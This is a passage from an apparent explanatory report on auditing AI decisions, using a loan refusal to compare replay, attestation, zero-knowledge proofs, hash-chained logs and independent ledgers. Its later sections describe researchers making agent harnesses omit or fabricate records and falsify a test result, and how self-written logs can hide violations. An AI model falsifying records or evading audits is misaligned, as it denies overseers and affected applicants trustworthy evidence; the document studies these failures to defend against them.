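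*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, including verification methods, and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. But Ansari concludes that these are ready only if the company cooperates, because a dishonest one may subvert the attestation or misstate which model it runs. He rated none of the twenty adequate against a well-resourced state. A lender is a much weaker opponent and would have little reason to break a modern chip to win a dispute over $9,000. For consumer credit, the chip's manufacturer is probably safer to trust than the lender.

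### A sealed policy and a proof

The third method does not depend on special hardware. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2016; final version 2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues want operators to be able to prove that they applied the same announced rules to everyone, even when the rules are secret. They call this *procedural regularity*.

A lender can combine two cryptographic tools, a *commitment* and a *zero-knowledge proof*. To make a commitment, the lender computes a short string from a document and a secret *opening key*, then publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the document's contents. If the lender later reveals the document and the key, anyone can confirm that this was the document it committed to. The key prevents people from guessing the contents, as they easily could from a bare hash of an income figure. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove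 a statement about the contents without revealing them.

For the loan, the procedure would be:

1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes commitment A to the program that carries out policy 7.2.
2. On 3 March, it makes commitment B to the applicant's inputs, including her income of $2,400 and repayments of $1,050.
3. It makes commitment C to the outcome, a refusal.
4. It computes a proof that the program in A, given the inputs in B, produces the outcome in C.
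5. Eighteen months later, her adviser verifies the proof without seeing the policy. If she takes the lender to court, the judge can order it to open the envelopes and can check that the contents match.

The lender cannot swap in a fairer policy after she complains, because the new policy would not match commitment A. Using the same commitment for every applicant also shows that the lender did not write a special rule for her. Kroll and colleagues add that a proof can establish particular properties of a secret policy, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

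In this case the method might have caught the lender's mistake in March of refusing her without requesting the missing payslip. If the sealed program required that request, and the inputs correctly stated that the lender had sent none, no valid proof of the refusal could exist. But if the programmers had included only the 40% cap, the proof would succeed and the applicant would be no better off. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching such proofs to the actions of AI agents, and warns that a proof that an action met a formal rule does not show that it was the right rule.

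Commitments without proofs are weaker. The lender could seal meaningless data, or destroy the opening key when the dispute begins. Kroll and colleagues point out that everyone would then know the lender had misbehaved, but not how, and suggest that a court might assume the worst about the missing contents. A proof made in March rules out meaningless data, but the lender could still lose the key, and the court would then be unable to read the policy. Like the other methods, a proof does not show whether $2,400 was the applicant's true income.

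### What it costs to prove a large model

A proof about a few lines of lending policy takes far less computation than one about a language model, which performs billions of calculations for every token. An earlier system, zkLLM, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per proof, according to *From Models to Services*.

Such proofs were much faster by November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. If each application needed a run of that length, a lender with a million applications a year would pay about $64,000 and keep three chips busy all year. A large lender could afford that, and could reduce the cost by proving only the refusals.

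Sable's overhead is low partly because it does not provide secrecy. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits open models and checkers who are allowed to see the applicant's data. A proof is large, at about 135 megabytes, but a checker can verify it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable can't produce an exact proof for the model in its usual form, because of the same rounding that makes replay difficult, so it proves a version that uses only whole numbers. On ordinary text, that version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The lender would have to make its decisions with the whole-number version, because a proof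 about a model it doesn't use would be worthless to the applicant.

Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the model secret. As Solberg describes it, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one chip. By default, each proof confirms only one token of the answer, and a looser option covers the rest. FlashProve does not check random choices, and it still passes an answer that someone has cut short.

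Song instead leaves the normal model unchanged. After each answer, the system proves a random sample of the calculations, allowing for ordinary rounding. At the default settings, a supplier could skip almost half of the calculations, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. These limits are meant to catch suppliers that switch to a cheaper model, and Song explicitly does not guarantee that it will detect small changes to an answer. That makes it a poor fit for the loan dispute, where a change as small as "3,000" to "2,400" would have a very large effect. It is also still slow, taking about seven and a half minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

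A lender can use different methods for different parts of a decision. It could prove that it applied its lending rule, which is small and secret, and use replay or attested hardware for the model that reads payslips. If the applicant agrees that her payslip showed $2,400, the checker doesn't need to verify the model that read it.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

The lender could also ask the model why it refused the loan, but the answer, however fluent, would not be evidence of how the model reached the decision. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by choosing likely tokens, and nothing in that process makes the explanation match the calculations behind the refusal. The model may write "insufficient income" simply because refusal letters often contain those words.

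Ku and Siddiqui's data include a small test of how stable such explanations are. In the Llama family, 38 of the 100 combinations of model and case gave the same decision all three times but worded the reasons differently. In the GPT-OSS family, 22 did. The count treated any change in the text as a difference, and two wordings can mean the same thing, so this doesn't show that the reasons were false. But a lender that stores one explanation is storing one of several the model might have written. Ku and Siddiqui conclude that such text is "not independent testimony" about the model's reasoning.

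Replay can show that the model generates the same explanation again, and an attestation or a proof can show that the stated model generated it, but none of the three methods can show that the explanation is correct.

A checker can confirm a reason that comes from a fixed rule. If the program records "repayments above 40% of income" only when an application fails that test, the checker can repeat the comparison. When the model itself makes the decision, the best available test is to change one input and run the model again. If the model consistently approves an application with an income of $3,000 and refuses the same application at $2,400, income made a difference, whatever reason the model wrote. A US lender that lets a model write the specific reasons it must give applicants may therefore be sending letters that nobody can support.

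### The three methods compared

| Method | Assurance | Cost | Secrecy | Suitability for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Exact for fixed rules. For a model, it shows that the stated version gives the same result, but not that this version ran in March | Low for rules. For models, from under 1% to about a third more running time, plus keeping the old model, software and hardware | Poor: the checker needs the inputs and the model or rules | Good if the lender controls the model; often impossible once a supplier withdraws it |
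| Attested hardware | Shows which program ran, and which model and policy if the program includes their hashes; relies on the chip's manufacturer | Moderate: special chips, and a program that someone has examined | Good: the checker can work from hashes and signatures | Good for models that the lender runs itself; otherwise depends on the supplier |
| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Strongest: shows that the sealed rules or model give the stated outcome on the sealed inputs, without trust in the lender or a chip manufacturer | Low for simple rules; for large models, tens of times the cost of running them | Very good with full zero knowledge; Sable's faster proofs lack it | Possible since 2026 for some open models, usually in a whole-number version |

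## How does tamper evidence work, and what can it not show?

Replays, attestations and proofs all compare a decision with something the lender stored in March. If an employee can change the stored record unnoticed, the checker will replay the wrong inputs. Tamper evidence makes such changes detectable, usually by linking each record's hash to the hash of the previous record. A log of four records illustrates the method and its limits.

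### A chain of four records

Suppose the lender opens a new log on 3 March, and its system makes four decisions that day:

1. It approves a loan of $4,000.
2. It refuses the applicant's request for $9,000, and records that it sent no request for her missing payslip.
3. It refuses a loan of $2,000.
4. It approves a loan of $12,000.

A *hash chain* gives each record a hash that also depends on every earlier record. If eᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function, then

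hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The two bars mean that the system joins the previous hash and the new record end to end before hashing them. For the first record, h₀ is a fixed starting value. The system must always write a record in the same format, because one extra space would change the hash.

To verify the chain, the checker recomputes each record's hash from the record and the previous stored hash, then compares the result with the hash stored for that record. Suppose an applicant complains, and an employee then changes record 2 to show that the system did request the payslip. Which check fails depends on how much else the employee changes.

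| What the employee replaces | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the text of record 2 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| the text and h₂ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| the text, h₂ and h₃ | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| the text, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each repair makes the next record fail its check, until the employee reaches the end of the log and nothing fails. The chain therefore reveals edits by people who can change one record but not the rest, but not edits by anyone who controls the whole log, because an ordinary computer can recompute even a million hashes in about a second.

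A secret key helps a little. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that can optionally compute the chain with a key, so that someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't repair the chain after changing an entry. The lender has the key to its own log, so it could still change an entry and repair the chain.

Removing the newest records, called *truncation*, is even easier because it requires no recomputing. If the employee deletes records 2, 3 and 4, record 1 is still a valid chain on its own, and the system's next decision becomes the new record 2. Checking the remaining links won't detect the deletion because they are all intact.

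### An external anchor

An *external anchor* is a fingerprint of the log held by someone the operator does not control. On the evening of 3 March, the lender sends an outsider the latest hash, h₄, and the number of records, 4. h₄ depends on all four records, so this one short string covers the whole log.

If the employee later rewrites record 2 and repairs the chain, the fourth hash no longer matches the anchor. If the employee truncates the log to one record, it is three short of the four recorded in the anchor. If the system then adds three new records, the count is right but the fourth hash still doesn't match. As with the hash of a single record, the checker has to get the anchor from the outsider, not the lender.

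| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited a record but left the hashes alone | detected | detected |
| Someone edited a record and recomputed every later hash | missed | detected, if the anchor is older than the edit |
| Someone removed the newest records | missed | detected, if the anchor covered them |
| The system wrote a false record | missed | missed |
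| The system never wrote the record | missed | missed |

An anchor protects only the records that were in the log when the lender sent the anchor. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, therefore treats an outside witness as showing that nobody has cut the log short up to the witnessed point, but not beyond it. Newer records are unprotected until the next anchor. In the system tested in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), up to several hundred records at a time were waiting for a signed checkpoint.

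How often to anchor depends on when someone might want to change a record. The loan applicant complains eighteen months after the refusal, so a nightly anchor would expose any change the lender made in response. A trader may want to change the time on an order ticket within minutes, before a nightly anchor could record the original. Computing fingerprints more often takes little time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured 97 milliseconds to combine 100,000 records into a single signed fingerprint.

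The outsider could be a regulator, a time-stamping authority or a newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts its fingerprints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It explicitly does not aim for completeness, because it protects the records that reach it but can't guarantee that every event is among them.

A mismatch doesn't show who changed the log or why, and a faulty disk or a badly programmed update can also break a chain. The lender needs a backup to recover the original contents of record 2.

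### Finding one record among a million

Hash chains are awkward for checking a single record. To connect record 2 to the anchored hash of a log with a million records, the checker has to recompute every link after it. This requires all 999,998 later records, which contain other people's financial information.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four loan records:

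1. The lender hashes each record separately, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q.
3. It hashes p and q together to get the *root*, and anchors the root.

Suppose the checker has the applicant's record and wants to know whether it was in the anchored log. The lender supplies two hashes, a and q, which form an *inclusion proof*. The checker hashes the record to get b, combines a with b to get p, combines p with q, and compares the result with the anchored root. The checker never sees the other three records.

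Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a proof for a log with 1,000,000 records needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the lender makes four more decisions on 4 March. It builds a tree over the new records, with root r, and hashes the old root together with r to get a new root for all eight. A checker who holds both anchored roots needs only r. If hashing the old root with r gives the new root, the first four records are unchanged. For other log sizes, the proof may need several hashes, but its length grows very slowly as the log grows.

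Consistency proofs let the checker keep only the latest anchor. Without these proofs, the lender could anchor the original log on Monday and a rewritten one on Tuesday, and entries from each would pass an inclusion test against that log's root.

### From time-stamps to public logs

Secure logging began with the problem of proving when a document was written. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way for an inventor to prove when an idea was first written down, even if the time-stamping service is dishonest. The service includes data from the previous certificate in each new one and tells each client who the next client is. Someone who doubts a date can ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the hash of the doubted document, and then ask the client after that.

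The service couldn't back-date a document without changing certificates that other people already held. Haber and Stornetta thought the only way left to cheat was to invent a chain of false certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an easier way to backdate a document. A dishonest client has the service stamp meaningless documents from time to time. Later, the service issues a certificate for a new document in place of one of these, with the old date. The chain now forks, and the service attaches genuine later certificates to the false branch. A challenger who follows that branch finds that every link is valid.

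The attack works because no one sees the whole chain. One remedy is to publish the hashes widely, for instance in a newspaper. Just credits this idea to Merkle and to later work by Haber, Stornetta and a colleague. The company Surety has used the 1991 ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding a New York Times with Surety's current hash circled in red. Surety would have to replace every copy of that newspaper to rewrite the chain unnoticed.

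Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, added protection against a break-in. They wanted to protect the log on a machine that an intruder might take over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method:

1. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. The machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each new entry.
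3. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash, and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key. The intruder can't work out the morning's keys from it, and so can't forge the morning's entries, but can make the machine write anything from noon onwards. The intruder can also delete the morning's entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time it checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

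This design protects the lender against intruders but gives the loan applicant much less protection. A lender that secretly keeps a copy of the starting key can compute every later key and rewrite the whole log, unless the trusted computer already has a copy of the original log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the first day, which is closer to the applicant's position. That party must repeatedly prove its honesty to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. The paper's main contribution is a form of Merkle tree that supports both inclusion and consistency proofs. To prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while the paper's prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor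 core, or 10,500 if another machine made the signatures.

Crosby and Wallach state that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it. If the lender knows that nobody will check a particular fingerprint, it can change whatever that fingerprint covers. It can also show different auditors different versions of the log. The auditors therefore have to compare fingerprints, or the lender has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

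Certificate Transparency applied these ideas across the web. A website's certificate is its issuer's statement that an encryption key belongs to that site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a certificate issuer, and Google's engineers began designing public logs that anyone could check for false certificates. Google launched its first log in March 2013, and the standard followed in June. When a log accepts a certificate, the log's operator signs a promise to include the certificate within a set time, and auditors can later check whether the operator kept the promise.

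The technology had changed only modestly since 2009, but the incentives were new. Website owners have good reason to watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome has required logging for all newly issued certificates since 2018, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a forger.

A lender's refusal takes full effect whether or not anyone logs it. Loan files must also stay private, so the applicant's neighbours can't help her by watching the log. The lender could still use part of the design by sending her, with the refusal letter, a signed receipt that gives the hash of her record and its place in the log. Beshane points out that someone who keeps such a receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record and an inclusion proof. If the lender can't, she has evidence that something is wrong without having seen the log.

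### Records that disappear in a crash

Truncation can also happen by accident. If a database crashes before saving its newest entries, it restarts with a shorter chain that still passes verification. Shaw gives the example of an AI agent that refunds a customer $450 just before such a crash. Later, nobody can find out who authorised the refund, and nothing in the log indicates that a record is missing.

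Shaw tested a system called Oathpost that decides whether an AI agent may take each action. It saves every decision in a hash chain before it answers the agent, and returns an error if it can't save the decision. A separate program recorded the answer to each request and afterwards compared these records with the chain.

Of the 70 runs, 65 included a deliberate fault. The 13 kinds of fault included killing the database, cutting its network connection, slowing it down and filling its storage. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision. The chains recorded each of those decisions exactly once, and all 70 chains passed verification.

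A result of zero could also mean that the comparison program could not detect losses. So Shaw ran a control in which the database reported each record as saved slightly before it was on disk, and then killed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the agent had already received, at least one in every run, but all five chains still verified. This is the most useful result in the study because it shows that a log can pass its integrity test straight after losing evidence.

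The opposite error was more common. The chain contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. For another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, the answer arrived after the two seconds that the agent's software normally waits. The chain therefore records decisions, not actions. In the loan case, a recorded approval wouldn't prove that the money was paid or even that the applicant was told about the approval.

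The main limits of the study are these:

- Shaw built both the system and the program that tested it, and ran everything on one laptop.
- The faults stopped programs but never cut the power, and the operator was honest throughout.
- The control proved that the test could detect missing decisions, but there was no similar control for duplicates or broken chains.
- By default, Oathpost's software lets an action go ahead when it gets no answer, and writes a note that no decision exists. An operator who wants the action blocked has to change that setting.

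Five runs for each fault are enough to recommend saving the record before answering, since the alternative lost evidence every time, but too few to estimate how rare a loss might be.

### What it costs to save first

Beshane measured how much time it takes to save a record before answering. The test system evaluates a simple policy, writes a record and returns a signed receipt. In its fast mode, the receipt includes a warning that the record may not survive a crash. In the safe modes, the system waits until the computer reports that the record is in permanent storage.

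| | Fast mode | Safe modes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 27,193 | about 242 |
| Typical wait per request | 0.14 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |

These figures are medians of 20 repetitions on one Apple computer, with four processes sending requests. Adding more processes didn't increase throughput in the safe modes, because records must join the log one at a time. With eight processes, the system still handled about 243 requests a second, and each request waited twice as long. Beshane tested components locally with one fixed policy, so a real service with a network and many users would give different figures.

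The trade-off barely matters to a lender. A lender with a million applications a year receives one every 32 seconds on average, and 242 records a second would be enough for about 20 million a day. That rate could be far too slow for a busy trading firm. Such a firm could save records in groups, waiting once per group and holding back each answer until its group is safely saved. Shaw suggests this but did not measure it.

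Giving up safety doesn't always make a system much faster. With the safe setting, Shaw's system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of answers within half a second. With the setting that lost records, it handled 59.6. Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds needed to add a record, and exchanges with the database and other work took the rest. An operator should measure its own system before deciding that saving first would make it too slow.

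### Records that disappear when several programs write at once

Records can also vanish while everything seems to be working. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, examined the log of a system that controls what AI agents may do on a computer. When the system handled one case at a time, the log was complete. When several programs wrote to it simultaneously, it silently lost records:

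- 9.66% with two writers;
- 21.93% with four;
- 31.32% with eight.

Some of the surviving lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning. Jing fixed the loss by making each program lock the file, write its record in one go and wait until the record was on disk. After that, no records went missing in tests with up to eight writers, each repeated five times, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

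The percentages come from one program on one machine, so they are weak evidence about other logs. But any supplier that tests its log with one request at a time would miss this fault. A lender's system might easily score several applications at once, and a hash chain computed over the surviving lines would still verify despite the missing ones.

Programs that write at the same time can also break a chain that nobody has tampered with. *enclawed* (2026), which describes security software for AI assistants, gives the case of two programs that both read h₂ as the latest hash. Each then writes a record linked to record 2, which makes the chain inconsistent. The software prevents this by making programs wait their turn to write. Shaw's and Beshane's systems do much the same with locks. A lender without this protection may have to persuade a court that a break in its chain was accidental.

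### Erasing personal data from a log that must not change

A hash chain exposes any change to a record, including a deletion that data protection law requires. If the lender deletes the applicant's income from record 2, check 2 fails from then on, exactly as it would after tampering.

The usual remedy is to store the applicant's file outside the log and put only its hash in the chain. When the lender deletes the file, the hash remains and every link still verifies.

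However, Beshane warns that hashing doesn't keep guessable fields confidential. Combining a guessable field, such as income, with a few others before hashing may not help much. Suppose the hashed file contains only a monthly income in whole dollars up to $20,000, a date of birth within a hundred years, and whether the lender approved the loan, which allows about 1.5 billion combinations. At ten million hashes a second, a modest rate for one computer, someone who knows the file's format can try them all in under three minutes. The combination that gives the stored hash is almost certainly the applicant's.

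Adding more fields makes guessing the file's contents harder for a stranger, but not for someone who already knows most of them. A former partner who knows everything in the file except her income has only 20,000 possibilities to try.

Inclusion proofs make the problem slightly worse. To prove that the applicant's record was in the four-record log, the lender hands over a, the hash of record 1. If that record is guessable, she can work out what the lender decided about someone else.

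The lender can prevent guessing as a commitment does, by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it. It stores that number with the file, not in the log. Each file needs its own number, because a shared one would expose every record to guessing if it leaked, and the lender couldn't delete it for one person without making everyone else's hashes uncheckable. To erase an applicant's data, the lender destroys both the file and its number, which leaves a hash that is useless for guessing. The legal doubt about whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure probably extends to this leftover hash.

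A dishonest lender could also use data protection law as an excuse to destroy the files most likely to embarrass it. The checker would see that record 2 once existed and that its contents are gone, but not whether the deletion was routine. A fixed schedule, such as deleting every refusal 25 months after the notice, helps because a file that disappears early stands out. Crosby and Wallach show how a log's operator can label the tree with facts about the records, such as their dates, and later prove that it deleted only records that the agreed rule allowed it to delete.

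## Can a record be trusted if only the audited party wrote it?

Tamper evidence can't help a loan applicant who believes that the lender recorded her case wrongly or left part of it out, because the lender wrote every entry in the log. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of an agent's records on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. A lender could reach the top grade with a log that no outsider had contributed to. To find out whether the log is complete and true, a checker needs something to compare it with.

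### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Suppose the lender says it always asks for missing documents before refusing anyone. That statement is too vague to check against any record. If a checker finds a refusal with no such request, the lender could reply that the rule began in April or covers only identity documents.

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

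- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule, meaning which evidence leads to which verdict.

An auditable version of the lender's claim might be that in March, the system emailed a request for any missing proof of income before refusing anyone for low documented income, as policy 7.2 requires. A checker could compare that claim with the lender's decision log and its email provider's delivery log, whereas "our system is fair" is too vague to check against records.

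Before accepting an engagement, a professional auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao applies the same questions to AI agents and sets out when each of the three verdicts fits a claim that every action obeyed a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records cover every action and each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the checker has to name the missing record. To establish a violation by omission, such as a lender's failure to send a request, the log that should contain the request must be complete for the period.

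### The emails that a person approved

In Zhao's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" from its AI agent. A signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

The auditable version of the firm's statement covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand. It is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

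Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, an authorisation server writes another, and the mail gateway writes the third. The authorisation server issues permissions called *grants*. The mail gateway handles every external email and computes a hash of each attachment.

| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it did |
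| An email of 4 March that appears in all three logs with the same recipient and attachment | This email complied | The server logged a person's approval four seconds before the gateway logged delivery |
| An email of 6 March to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant in the server's complete log | The March claim is contradicted | The policy requires a grant, and a confirmation is not one |
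| An email with no grant in the agent's log, sent during an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email | The grant may have existed |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log, where the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable for this email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

The email of 6 March alone contradicts the claim about the whole month. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so the entry shows only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account. The user may well have meant to send the email. The finding is that the firm didn't follow its policy, not that the user was careless or that anyone is legally liable.

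The fourth email shows that an independent log can reveal a gap without explaining it. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which program sent each message, so a checker could tell the agent from a person using its account.

All three logs belong to the same firm. Zhao treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them. This is reasonable if the audited party is the agent and the team responsible for it, but less reassuring to an outsider in a dispute with the whole firm. For example, a log from a lender's IT department is better evidence than one from its lending system, but a loan applicant still has reason to want a record from outside the lender.

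### Why one exception is enough and a clean log is not

Zhao proves that some claims can't be supported from the audited party's records alone, however good those records look. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. Now compare two histories of the lender's March:

- In history A, the lender refused two applicants for low documented income and asked both for their missing payslips first. It logged both refusals and both requests.
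- In history B, it did all of that, and it also refused a third applicant without asking. It left her out of the log.

The logs are identical, but the claim that the lender always asked is true in A and false in B. The proof takes four steps:

1. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in B.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in A.
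4. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

The same argument works for a log of any length. Adding one unrecorded violation to any history in which the claim is true makes the claim false but leaves the log unchanged. A sound rule that reads only the lender's own records can therefore never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and external anchors don't change this, because they cover the entries in the log, which are the same in both histories.

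Claims about human approval have the same problem. Suppose the lender claims that an underwriter approved every large loan, but only the lender's system records the approvals. If she had approved none of them and the system had marked them approved anyway, the records would be the same.

Contradicting a claim is much easier than confirming it. Suppose the lender's log records that it refused the applicant for low documented income while her second payslip was missing, and the email company's complete log contains no request to her. Those records are consistent only with the lender refusing her without asking for the payslip, so the verdict is "contradicted", whatever other records are missing.

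An applicant needs to show only one violation, while a lender that wants to show it treated everybody properly needs independent evidence that would reveal a violation in any of its applications. This asymmetry helps the applicant, but the lender's burden seems fair because the lender decides how its system keeps records.

The proofs rest on assumptions that real disputes won't always meet. The independent writer must accurately record whatever passes through it, and the audited party must be unable to alter those records. The proofs also assume that the audited party may leave actions out but doesn't invent them. Credit bureaus and email companies make mistakes, so a checker should investigate a mismatch before treating it as a violation. The proofs give only necessary conditions, so an independent log is not enough to support a claim if the lender can bypass it.

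### What readers noticed, and what a second writer found

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI models can check an agent's record. The program that runs an agent, called a *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened.

An audit of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for writing software, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the frameworks and reached these verdicts, and another company's model agreed with fifteen of the sixteen. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not these verdicts.

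The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as Zhao's proof predicts, because the harness computed the chain over the false records.

Records were also incomplete when nobody had interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again without saving the reply or the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving invalid calls, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate log.

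In the main experiment, five harnesses each attempted fourteen software tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real systems, and six came from a public set of software bugs. The researchers later repeated the tasks with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI.

When they had a record, the three AI models acting as readers named the software's fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. They were much worse at judging whether the passages they quoted rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 96% did, but by the researchers' rule only 41% did. Claude Sonnet 5 overestimated by 18 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 46.

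To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one, or added one for an event that never happened. Each reader judged originals and altered copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
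| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem where tampering is rare. If 10 of a lender's 1,000 files had been altered, a reader as accurate as Claude would flag about 5 of them, along with about 51 unaltered files.

These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers kept fixing the script that made the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could not identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. A DeepSeek model still identified it 61% of the time. Clumsier edits would be easier to spot, and newer models may detect more alterations.

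The researchers' remedy was to have a separate program keep its own ledger at two points the harness could not avoid. It logged every message between the harness and the model, and every process the harness started or file it changed. Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and an entry found only in the record had been fabricated or rewritten.

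The fairest test used 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed every comparison rule before any record existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It correctly reported that 15 of those clean records were missing material, which SWE-agent had dropped.

An earlier test shows why it matters to fix the rules first. Harnesses legitimately add some text, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. On the DeepSeek runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. When the researchers added exemptions after reading the records, it flagged 1 clean record. A lender that installed such a system should expect false alarms until it has learned what its own software normally writes.

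The researchers also tried a harness that falsified what the model saw as well as the record. It changed a failed software test to a passed one before the model saw the result, so the ledger of messages contained the false result too. The ledger of processes had separately logged that the test program ended in failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the loan case, the equivalent would be software that changed $3,000 to $2,400 before the figure reached the model. A log of the model's messages would accurately record the $2,400 it received, so the checker would need the employer's payroll record to discover the change.

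The ledger needed to store only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It actually stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

The method assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. The researchers enforced this in the GPT-5.5 runs by isolating the harness's network connection. They also gave an adversary full knowledge of the comparison rules and repaired the one gap it found. The ledger still omits some things, such as what the last program in a run printed, because that output never goes back to the model. It does log whether that program succeeded.

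For the loan applicant, the most important assumption is that the operator, here the lender, is honest. The lender runs the ledger, so the ledger protects the lender against faulty or deceptive software but doesn't protect the applicant against the lender. The model supplier's own copies of the calls are a partial remedy. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Such copies would be good evidence against a lender that had rewritten its ledger, if the supplier still had them eighteen months later.

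The study covered short software tasks and a single operator, so its detection rates may not apply to lending. The hash chain result should still apply, because it depends on who wrote the record and not on the type of task.

### Receipts from the other side of a transaction

A company that receives a request from an AI agent can keep its own evidence of it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello in which the receiving service signs a receipt. If the lender's agent requested a credit report, it would work like this:

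1. The agent presents a token that authorises the request and contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
2. The credit bureau provides the report or refuses.
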